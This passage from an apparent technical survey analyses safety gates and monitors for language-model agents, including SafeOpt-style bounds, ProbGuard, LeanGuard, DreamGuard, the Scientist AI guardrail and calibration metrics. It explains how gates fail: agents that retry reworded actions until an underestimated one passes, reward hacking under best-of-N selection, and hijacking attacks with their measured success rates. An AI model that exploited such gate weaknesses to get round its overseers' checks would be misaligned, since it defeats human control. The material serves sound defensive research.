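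*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a learned safety classifier to steer the model's internal state away from unsafe regions as the model writes. It assumes a form of smoothness in how the internal state changes from one word to the next. SafeOpt instead needs a limit on how fast harm in the outside world can change as the representation changes. A classifier that is right 91% of the time doesn't provide that limit, because its errors could be anywhere, including right next to a safe example.

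The Bayesian bound doesn't need a distance. The question of which actions resemble each other becomes part of writing the hypotheses instead.

### Harm that nobody sees

SafeOpt requires a measurement after every trial of how much safety margin was left. An agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong person may get only a message that the email was sent. The harm might appear weeks later, or the recipient might never mention the file.

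Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell which action caused the harm. To label data for the guardrail *DreamGuard* (2026), its developers looked for the earliest action in each unsafe run that would cause a concrete hazard. Where the source had no reliable labels, a language model proposed one, and two people reviewed it using the whole record, including what happened afterwards. If they still couldn't identify the step reliably, the developers left the run out of their timing measurements. A gate that learns from live use would often have less evidence about which action was harmful.

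Refusals create another gap, known as the selective-labels problem, because an action's outcome is visible only if the gate allows the action. Suppose a gate allows 900 actions out of 1,000 and refuses 100, and 9 of the allowed actions do harm. If all the refused actions would have done harm, the miss rate is 9/109, or about 8%, and the false-block rate is zero. If none would have, the miss rate is 9/9, or 100%, and the false-block rate is 100/991, or about 10%. The gate's own record can't narrow these ranges, however carefully someone checks the 900 allowed actions.

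The Bayesian bound remains valid despite this problem. When the gate refuses an action, every hypothesis predicts that the action will have no outcome, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights unchanged. But this also means the refusal provides no evidence about whether it was correct. A mistaken hypothesis that makes a harmless kind of action look dangerous can therefore stay in the plausible set indefinitely, and the gate will keep refusing such actions.

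The missing labels for refused actions have to come from outside the gate's normal operation. Letting a random sample of those actions run would provide labels but would cause real harm. A person can review the refusals instead, though this works better for judging whether an action was permitted than for predicting what a complicated script would have done. Running the script in a copy of the system can show what it does, but not whether the user would have minded.

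### No second trial

SafeOpt measures the same action several times to average out noise. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't repeat the deletion to measure it again. Even a reversible action may never recur in the same form, because the files, the user's instructions and the agent itself keep changing.

A sandbox makes repeated trials possible again when an action's effects can be copied. The agent can delete a test database a hundred times if somebody restores it after each trial. Research on exploration by language-model agents relies on this freedom. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) prompts an agent to execute actions instead of assuming what they do, and to keep track of which ones are irreversible. That is sensible advice in a simulation, but on a live system the agent would discover that an action is irreversible by taking it.

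The alternative is to treat many different actions as repetitions of one kind, such as "deletes files outside the project". This gives plenty of data, but, as with partial hypotheses, it raises the question of which actions are similar enough to group together.

### Why proposals are not a random sample

A gate's error can be small on average but large for the actions an agent proposes. If the gate refuses one way of doing a task, the agent may try another, and the version that gets through is more likely to be one whose risk the gate underestimated. This can happen even when the agent has no intention to deceive.

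Suppose an agent can carry out the same harmful plan in many ways, each with a true risk of 0.30. The gate's estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the refusal threshold C is 0.2. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest one falls as the number of versions grows:

| Versions | Expected lowest estimate | Chance that at least one passes |
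|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

The chance in the last column is 1 − 0.84ᴺ for N versions, because the gate has an 84% chance of refusing each version. In practice, a gate's errors on similar commands are probably correlated, so 100 rewordings of one command give the agent far fewer than 100 independent chances.

The threshold alone introduces a bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case that matches the first row of the table, where a single candidate is one standard deviation on the wrong side of the cut-off. If it is accepted anyway, the error in its favour averages about 1.53 standard deviations, so the gate's estimate for an action that passes here is too low by about 0.15.

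Now suppose the versions really do differ in risk, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Choosing the one with the lowest estimate then has some benefit. The same paper gives the average error of the chosen candidate's estimate as

(1 − q) σ κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, q is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. With ten versions, q = 0.5, σ = 0.141 and κ = 1.54, so the error is about 0.11. The chosen version looks like a 0.08 risk, and its true risk averages 0.19. That is better than 0.30, but more than twice what the gate reports.

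If the gate had access to q, it could correct for this by moving each estimate halfway back to the mean. An exact Bayesian posterior makes this correction automatically if its prior is right. But an agent usually picks the most useful version that passes, not the one that looks safest. If risky shortcuts are often the most useful, the agent will tend to pick versions with high true risk as well as low estimates.

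#### The effect in a robot experiment

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured this effect with simulated robots. A model proposed up to 75 short action sequences at each decision, and a verifier predicted the result of each one. The team deliberately introduced errors into the verifier, such as 10 centimetres of random noise in the predicted positions of objects. One of the selection rules worked much like a gate, discarding every sequence that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and choosing the remaining one that made the most progress on the task.

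With position noise, this rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75. The team also tested a rule that weighed safety against progress, this time making the verifier's simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly instead of adding position noise. The number of unsafe choices that the verifier had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 when the arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. A stricter rule based on the same predictions couldn't have caught these choices, because the predictions showed no violation.

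Across all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 under the weighing rule reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, the share fell to 4.5%, so the imperfect one achieved about a fifth of the possible reduction. On some tasks, more candidates led to more violations. In one that involved placing a banana, violations rose from 40% to 80% of episodes as the number of candidates went from 5 to 50, though each setting had only ten episodes.

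### A Markov chain learned from the agent's behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier version called Pro2Guard) is one of the most direct applications of the shield idea to language-model agents. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The system then records the agent at work, counts how often it moves from one state to another, and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

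Adding one to each count keeps the model from assigning zero probability to an accident that isn't in the data. If the agent has left a state 20 times and three next states are possible, a move that never occurred gets a probability of (0 + 1)/(20 + 3), or about 4%.

The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. In an invented example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely with probability 0.7 and walks away with probability 0.3. Once away, at each step it returns with probability 0.5, stays away with probability 0.3, and causes a fire with probability 0.2. If k and a are the probabilities of staying safe from the kitchen and from outside it, then

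k = 0.7 + 0.3a

a = 0.5k + 0.3a

The solution is k = 0.89 and a = 0.64. A monitor that requires at least a 0.7 probability of avoiding harm does not intervene while the agent is in the kitchen, but intervenes when the agent walks away, before anything has gone wrong. This is equivalent to a gate that refuses when the probability of harm exceeds C = 0.3.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The required probability of staying safe is in brackets:

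| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent (0.5) | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent (0.9) | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan (0.9) | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, but also most of the work. Warning the agent preserved far more of the work, though about one run in seven was still unsafe. The threshold mattered even more in a test with self-driving software, which doesn't use a language model. On safe drives, the false-alarm rate was 0% with a required probability of 0.3, 75% with 0.5 and 100% with 0.7.

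The method includes a theorem that limits the error in the calculated probability. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, each household task would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. Wang and colleagues used 30, so the theorem doesn't cover the monitors they tested, although their results show that the monitor can be useful.

More runs wouldn't fix a poor choice of facts, because the theorem takes that choice as given. If the risk also depends on whether there is a pan on the stove and nobody included that fact, the chain merges dangerous and harmless situations into one state. Grouping situations replaces SafeOpt's smoothness assumption with a stronger one, that all situations in a group behave identically. Choosing the facts is fairly easy for a stove, but for a coding agent somebody would have to find a short list that covers deleted branches, leaked passwords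 and misunderstood instructions.

### Contracts between layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing the problem into parts that different methods can check. Under a probabilistic assume-guarantee contract, if a component's assumption holds, its guarantee holds with at least a stated probability. Of the three layers they describe, the user layer checks a plan against instructions and policies, the operational layer checks whether the agent may act in the current situation, and the functional layer controls execution. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

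If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure. All three therefore hold with probability at least

1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) − (1 − p₃) = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

At 0.95 per layer, the bound is 0.85. It holds even if the layers don't fail independently. If they always failed together, for instance because they all used the same language model, the true figure would be 0.95 and the bound would be too low.

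The arithmetic is sound, but this is a position paper with illustrative numbers, and someone still has to measure each layer's probability. Bensalem and colleagues explain that the usual statistics don't apply directly, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps and replacing the underlying model means measuring everything again. The user layer also has to determine whether a plan matches what the user meant, so the contract specifies where the uncertain definition of harm enters the system but doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

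### Safety filters from robotics

Pandya and colleagues keep the mathematics of robot control but let a language model read the situation as text. Their guardrail, ReGuard, estimates

V = max over policies of (min over time of the safety margin),

which is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard estimates the same quantity for each proposed action and substitutes a safer action when the estimate isn't positive, so a refusal comes with a way out.

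In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs when it chose every action itself. A version with direct access to the simulator's state did so in 85%. As a monitor, ReGuard overestimated its own ability to recover, recognising only 56% of the proposed actions after which its recovery policy failed. In the shopping task, it kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting points, the same number as GPT-4o without special training.

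ReGuard learned from simulators that measure how close each run came to failure. These simulators provide the feedback and repetition that live agents lack. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that building such simulators is still an open problem for many kinds of agent.

Social settings are harder still, because there may be no agreed margin to measure. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, use a second model to check each proposed response against written constraints, and to filter, regenerate or redirect it. They applied this system to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming difficult situations in schools. They say it gives no absolute formal guarantee, because the state of the conversation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into tests.

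### Safe exploration without a distance

*Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian optimisation with a language model, searching large sets of discrete candidates for the one with the highest reward. It shows that such a search doesn't need a hand-designed measure of distance between candidates, but it doesn't address how to stay within an unknown safety limit during the search.

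Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do address that problem. They start from a policy that is known to be safe enough, such as an older version of a model, and a new policy optimised for performance. Nobody knows how harmful the new policy is, but both policies' probabilities for any given action can be calculated. Each past action of the safe policy can therefore be reweighted by

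new policy's probability / safe policy's probability,

and the weighted average of the recorded harm estimates the new policy's harm.

For example, suppose the safe policy deletes files in 1% of its steps and a fifth of those deletions do harm, so 0.2% of all steps are harmful deletions. If a new policy deletes files in 10% of its steps and the same share do harm, that figure would rise to 2%. Capping the ratio at 3 limits deletions to 3% of steps and harmful deletions to 0.6%.

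The method uses the safe policy's data to choose the cap. Prinster and colleagues start from the most cautious cap and stop before the first one whose estimated risk, with a correction, exceeds the user's limit. Taking the boldest policy that still looks safe would bring back the selection bias, since it favours policies whose risk the data understate. The guarantee applies to average harm and doesn't certify individual actions.

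The approach was tested on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. In molecule design, a moderate limit on risk even improved performance, because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that couldn't be made.

This replaces SafeOpt's single safe action with a whole safe policy and doesn't need a measure of distance between actions. It still needs a record of which past actions did harm, and an unchanging environment. The cap also limits exploration, because an action that the safe policy almost never takes remains rare even at three times its original probability. The agent can therefore use familiar actions more often but can hardly try new ones.

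## From a written rule to a probability of harm

Some rules need no estimate of harm. If a company caps an agent's spending at 100 dollars a day, the gate adds the proposed purchase to what the agent has already spent that day and refuses if the total is above 100. It can also look up whether a user still has access to a file, or whether a manager has approved a refund. Each check gives a yes or no answer, so the gate needs no prior or refusal threshold.

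### Rules that code can check

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% state no safety rules. Another 24% state only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without explaining what is unsafe. Only five benchmarks have checkable rules that apply to all of an agent's tasks, and all five are for agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings.

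Hong and colleagues then examined the rules of two of these benchmarks, plus a set that language models wrote for a medical-records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. Most of these need only a simple check, for example that the person cancelling a ticket is the one who booked it. Code could enforce 17 of the 18 rules for an in-car assistant, but only 34 of the 57 for medical records. Ten of those 34 still need a medical expert to supply details such as dosage units.

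With GPT-5 as the agent and the full rules in its instructions, the results were:

| Agent | Runs breaking a checkable rule, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks block every call that would violate these rules, so violations fall to zero. More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks on as without them, although the difference on airline tasks is too small to mean much. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns from the error message why the call failed and tries something else, whereas without the block it would have finished with the wrong result.

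### LeanGuard

The code that does the checking can have bugs too. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) implements its gate in Lean 4, a programming language that can check proofs about programs. The gate allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, no rule forbids it, every requirement set by the rules holds, and every check runs without an error. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. The team proved that the program's decision matches the mathematical meaning of the rules for every possible history.

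The gate takes its facts from the live database and its own log, so it ignores a note planted in a document saying that the customer has approved a payment. It logs each allowed call before the call runs. Otherwise, an agent that had spent 60 of its 100 dollars could send two 40-dollar purchases at the same moment, and both would pass.

The team tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. At least 33 of the agents' forbidden calls took effect without the gate, and none did with it. Task success was 72.7% without the gate. With the gate, it was 70.9% when refusals named the broken rule, a difference that could be due to chance, and 68.9% when refusals gave no reason.

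Lean can also search for a similar call that the rules would allow. In a replay of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, it found a correction for 88 and proved it acceptable, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on task success is unknown.

A second test used attacks that try to hijack the agent. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the rate at which agents completed legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The team had given the agents permission only to read, so most useful work was impossible. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require write access, legitimate success stayed at about 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. How much legitimate work exact enforcement blocks therefore depends on how well the rules fit the work. Enforcement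 also covers only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from giving dangerous medical advice in its reply.

There is no proof that the formal rules match the written policy. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Sankar and colleagues also used a model as a judge to check the runs against the original policy, and it flagged 6.5% of the runs in which the gate gave reasons for its refusals. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, such as objecting to roaming on a phone that was abroad. Others concerned requirements that the formal rules had left out.

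Some vague rules can be made exact, but they lose some of their meaning. One airline rule tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that code could enforce this by blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I'd like some money back" would then get nothing. A rule about "confidential" files or "authorised" changes would lose even more of its meaning if it were turned into code this way, so the gate has to estimate what the rule's author meant.

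### A rule as evidence of an intention

The early model for this kind of inference is *Inverse Reward Design* by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017). A designer writes a reward function for a robot with certain training environments in mind. Instead of obeying it literally, the robot treats it as evidence about the reward the designer really wants. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they considered:

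P(written | true) = exp(βU) / Z

Here U is how well the robot would do in those environments, by the true reward, if it followed the written one. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Z is the sum of exp(βU) over everything the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | written) ∝ P(true) × exp(βU) / Z.

The same calculation works for a rule. Suppose a manager writes "never send customer data" and could have written "never email customer records". The manager may want to protect only records that identify a person (intention A) or anything derived from customer data (intention B), and the two are equally likely beforehand. Let U be the number of situations, out of four that the manager thought about, in which a wording gives the answer the manager wants:

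| | "customer data" | "customer records" | Probability of writing "customer data" (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention A | 3 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Intention B | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |

The posterior weight of B is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. Another intention, B′, agrees with B in all four situations but would let the agent send data to the company's backup provider. Because the manager never thought about backups, the written rule is equally probable under B and B′ and doesn't change their relative weights. A rule is evidence only about the situations its author had in mind, and often nobody has thought of the dangerous actions.

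Inverse reward design handles this with risk-averse planning. The robot draws several candidate rewards from the posterior and chooses the plan whose worst result among them is best:

best plan = argmax over plans of (min over candidate rewards of the plan's reward)

In the paper's example, the designer considered grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava. Suppose each dirt square carries a penalty of 1, and the written reward has no term for lava, so its literal penalty is 0. A short route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a long route crosses ten squares of dirt. The literal penalties are 4 and 10. If one candidate reward sets the penalty for lava at 10 per square, the short route's penalty could be 24, so the cautious robot takes the long route. A robot that averages over the candidates would take the short route unless that candidate had a weight above 0.3. In the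 paper's simulations, robots that planned cautiously entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

But the cautious robot would make the same detour around clover, because the written reward doesn't cover clover either. The method also depends on the written reward working well in the situations the designer considered. If the manager wrote the wrong word, a high β makes the gate assign high probability to the wrong intention.

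Taking the minimum over candidate rewards also requires a common reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate can change which candidate gives the lowest value, even though it doesn't change which plan that candidate favours. Measuring harm requires a common reference point too.

### Worse than what?

Suppose half of all patients with a disease survive untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through a side effect. Survival is the same, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it, about 10% of the total if the side effect strikes at random. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use this example in *Counterfactual harm* to argue that an agent can't avoid harm by looking only at outcomes. They define the harm of an action as the average of

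max(0, value of the outcome under the default action − value of the actual outcome)

over what might have happened to the same person under the default. The first treatment then does no harm. However, nobody ever observes both outcomes for one patient, so a gate using this definition needs a causal model as well as a record of results.

The rule also needs a default outcome to compare the action with. Suppose a web host will close tonight and an agent moves a customer's site elsewhere, losing a tenth of the pages. The move does no harm compared with doing nothing, which would lose the whole site, but it does harm compared with a competent move. The first comparison is the useful one for a gate that can only allow or refuse the move, though the customer will probably complain based on the second. If the gate can also send the job back to be done properly, the second comparison matters for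 its decision too.

Comparing an action with inaction can also miss some harms. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that a faulty clean-up job would have deleted an hour later. The owner ends up no worse off than if the agent had done nothing, yet most people would say that the agent did the damage. For such cases, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern ask whether the action actually caused the bad outcome, using a formal account of causation that allows for backup causes. They measure the loss against a default level of wellbeing, which need not result from any particular default action. This approach counts the deletion as harm, matching intuition, but it requires someone to set the default level.

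Their *Quantifying Harm* (2023) also examines harm that is uncertain or affects many people. It shows that the obvious method, multiplying each person's harm by its probability and adding up the results, can give unacceptable answers. A familiar difficulty with such sums is that enough trivial annoyances outweigh a death. A gate that labels outcomes simply as "harm" or "no harm" avoids the arithmetic only because whoever wrote the labels has already decided how to weigh the harms.

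### When informed people disagree

Existing benchmarks already conflict over when an agent may share private information. Hong and colleagues compare one benchmark that requires the agent to ask permission every time with another that requires it to share when the social context is suitable. In a third benchmark, one task treats a question about whether a sales lead "should be considered qualified" as a privacy violation, while another requires an answer to almost the same question.

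Suppose 100 well-informed reviewers look at an action, and 70 call it acceptable while 30 call it harmful. One way to model this is to assume that there is a correct answer and that each reviewer finds it 80% of the time. Each vote then multiplies the odds by 4 in favor of the answer it supports. Starting from even odds, the 40 extra votes for "acceptable" make the odds 4⁴⁰ to 1, or about 10²⁴ to 1, that the action is harmless. The gate therefore assigns a probability of harm of about 10⁻²⁴, although 30% of the reviewers called the action harmful.

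When reviewers disagree because their values differ, a better model estimates the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer would object, instead of treating the disagreement as noise. With more reviews, this estimate settles near 0.30. The refusal threshold C then works as a voting rule, since C = 0.2 lets the objectors block the action and C = 0.4 doesn't. A cautious gate that treats each view as a hypothesis gives a veto to every minority whose view is above the plausibility cut-off.

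Neither number is the probability that the action is actually harmful, and it isn't clear that such a probability exists. The Bayesian bound requires a true hypothesis, and if no fact settles who is right about harm, the data can't either. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* takes a similar view. It limits its accuracy claims to statements that are definitely true or false, and doesn't promise convergence to moral truth. The practical solution is to have the gate predict something that has a definite answer, such as whether the owner of the files would object or how the company's compliance officer would rule, though someone still has to decide whose answer counts.

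### The Scientist AI Predictor

The Predictor that Bengio's team propose would estimate the probability that statements are true, including statements about what an action would cause. They would count only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements as facts. For almost everything else, such as the no-errors log entry, the training data would record only that the claim was made, along with its source and date.

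The Predictor then has to explain why people said what they did. For each claim, a component called the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. The Predictor assigns a probability to each explanation, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the data. This is supposed to teach the Predictor whether a claim is true as well as how likely people are to make it.

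Training would minimise a loss that reaches zero only when every answer matches the Bayesian posterior given the data. Training must never favour a version of the Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. For example, if developers chose between versions by whether their forecasts came true after release, they might favour a version whose forecasts influence events.

#### The guardrail

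The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an output, p₁, with the probability if it abstains, p₀:

increase = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

It withholds the output if this increase in log-odds reaches a set margin. (The paper calls this margin α, but it is unrelated to the plausibility cut-off.) This test is another counterfactual comparison, with abstention as the default.

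The log-odds scale gives great weight to small risks. With a margin of 0.5, the guardrail withholds an output that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds rise by 0.70. It releases one that raises the probability from 50% to 60%, which adds ten times as much risk but raises the log-odds by 0.41. A gate with C = 0.2 would release the first output and withhold the second. For the deletion of old branches, the averaged probability of harm was 0.104. If leaving the branches alone has a 0.001 chance of doing harm, deleting them raises the log-odds by about 4.8, so the guardrail would stop the deletion at almost any reasonable margin.

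The comparison depends on abstaining being the safe choice, but it was not safe once the agent had taken a service offline. Bengio's team accept that an agent needs a conservative default action instead of abstaining.

#### The theorem

The paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a Predictor that helps to bring about harm. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with always abstaining. Group all possible Predictors into bands with similar loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let K be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

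P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ K × R.

Within each band the probability is at most K × R, so the average over bands is too. If R were one in a billion and K were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

Nobody can compute K or R directly, so the case rests on informal arguments that both are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous turns with each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

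The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and they might well have a common cause. A Predictor that generally underrates slow manipulation would get all 10,000 turns wrong. Bengio's team acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors have little effect on the loss. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in a band, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

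The argument for a small K is that training contains no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour the dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if dangerousness were correlated with something that training rewards.

#### What the theorem leaves out

Because the theorem defines danger by the posterior, it excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A Predictor could count as safe if it perfectly matched a posterior dominated by hypothesis M1, which assigned a probability of 1% to a harm whose true probability was 50%. This is probably the most important exclusion for a gate meant to stop rare and unfamiliar harms. Bengio's team also exclude deliberate misuse, data chosen to steer the posterior, and the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

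Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of 50 outputs raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.1 and the increases add up, the total is 5. This multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises a 0.1% risk to about 13%, even though each increase is well under a margin of 0.5. The team therefore have to assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the risk of the whole sequence within the limit.

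The training method, like the relabelling of claims, exists only as a set of requirements. The Predictor also isn't meant to start from an existing language model, so a developer can't get one by adjusting a current system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the July announcement of the paper, describes the experiments for testing the assumptions as proposals. LawZero's *Research* page presents the concept and related studies, such as one on whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity, but no test of a working Predictor. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* still described the system as under construction.

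### Judges, guard models and DreamGuard

Most existing gates estimate harm more directly. The simplest method is to give a language model the rules, the agent's history and the proposed action, and ask for a verdict. This needs no training examples, so the model can apply a new rule immediately. But it usually commits to one reading of the rule without showing how plausible the other readings were. Asking for a probability doesn't necessarily fix this, because the number may not match how often harm occurs.

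A trained guard model learns from examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. It can be smaller and faster, but what it classifies as harmful depends on the labels. If the labellers disagreed about some cases or never considered backups, its classifications can be unreliable there, and the user can't see which ones are affected.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of harmful actions and blocks 10% of acceptable ones, all independently. A majority vote misses about 10% and blocks about 3%. Refusing an action whenever any judge flags it reduces misses to 0.8% but raises false blocks to 27%. This approach resembles a cautious gate with three hypotheses, except that there is no guarantee that at least one judge interprets the written rule correctly. Three copies of one model will tend to misinterpret a rule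 in the same way, so the benefit is likely to be smaller than in this example.

These methods don't necessarily look ahead. An agent may find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link, and only the last step looks dangerous by itself. *DreamGuard* keeps a compact numerical summary of everything the agent has done, updates it for each proposed action and predicts the summary that will follow the action. It uses this prediction to compute two scores, one for immediate harm and one for danger that is building up. The training target for the second score is 1 at a harmful step and smaller for steps that come longer before it. The system blocks the action if the first score is high, and pauses the agent if a combination of both is high.

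The team compared it with other guardrails on recorded agent runs. In each cell, the first number is the share of unsafe runs caught and the second is the share of safe runs flagged:

| Guardrail | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (trained content classifier) | 41% / 78% | 67% / 6% | 16% / 0% |
| GuardAgent (language model that writes checks) | 89% / 67% | 58% / 31% | 46% / 4% |
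| AgentDoG 1.5 (guard model trained for agents) | 56% / 59% | 77% / 20% | 25% / 2% |
| SafePred (language model that predicts consequences) | 37% / 44% | 34% / 5% | 38% / 1% |
| DreamGuard | 96% / 4% | 77% / 29% | 74% / 14% |

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with about six seconds for GuardAgent. Its result on SafetyDrift was near-perfect, but its training data came from other runs in the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, which tests attacks hidden in the material an agent reads, AgentDoG caught the same share of unsafe runs as DreamGuard and flagged fewer safe ones.

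Looking ahead seems to reduce false alarms. On a fourth benchmark, DreamGuard caught 77% of unsafe runs and flagged 10% of safe ones. When it scored the current state instead of the predicted next one, it caught about as many unsafe runs but flagged 25% of safe ones. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of task utility, the best balance among the guardrails tested.

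On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened about 3.6 steps before the harmful action on average. These interventions count as successes when whole runs are scored, but many would count as false blocks if each action were scored separately, because the blocked action would not have done harm by itself and the agent might have changed course.

DreamGuard computes its combined score with a "noisy-or" rule, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), which gives the chance that at least one of three independent causes leads to harm. But b and c are two running averages of the same danger score, so the rule counts the same evidence twice and the combined score isn't a probability of harm. If a is 0 and both averages are 0.3, the combined score is 0.51.

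## Whether stated probabilities of harm match what happens

A gate that refuses above C = 0.2 treats a score of 0.2 as a 20% chance of harm, but the scores of current guard models are often not accurate probabilities. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested six public guards on agent runs and on policies supplied with each case. Each guard's confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on at least one of three benchmarks.

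### Measuring calibration

Scores are calibrated if about 20% of the actions scored 0.2 do harm, and likewise for every other score. To check this, a tester groups actions with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share that did harm. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score, and the points lie near the diagonal if the scores are calibrated.

Here is an invented test with 1,000 actions:

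| Stated probability of harm | Actions | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 900 | 9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions in each group:

ECE = Σ (actions in group / all actions) × gap

Only the third group has a gap, and it holds 2% of the actions, so the ECE is 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. Researchers usually call calibration poor only above 10 points. But the error in this group doubles the miss rate. With C at 0.2, the gate allows the whole group and misses 24 of the 40 harmful actions. If it had scored the group correctly at 0.60, it would have missed 12.

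The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. It needs no groups, whereas the ECE can change with the number of groups, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. It also rewards telling actions apart. A gate that scored every action at 0.04, the overall rate of harm in the example, would have an ECE of zero and be useless. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a standard way to separate the two qualities:

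Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' harm rates lie from the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on that overall rate. In the example, the sum is 0.00405 − 0.01864 + 0.03840 = 0.0238. The gate that always outputs 0.04 has zero resolution and scores 0.0384.

A third measure, log loss, is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). If a guard gives a harmful action a probability of 0.001, that case adds 6.9 to the log loss before averaging, but it can't add more than 1 to the Brier score. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly identical ECEs for Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard, 12.7 and 12.6 points. Their log losses, however, are 1.69 and 0.50, which suggests that Llama Guard 4 is much more often nearly certain and wrong.

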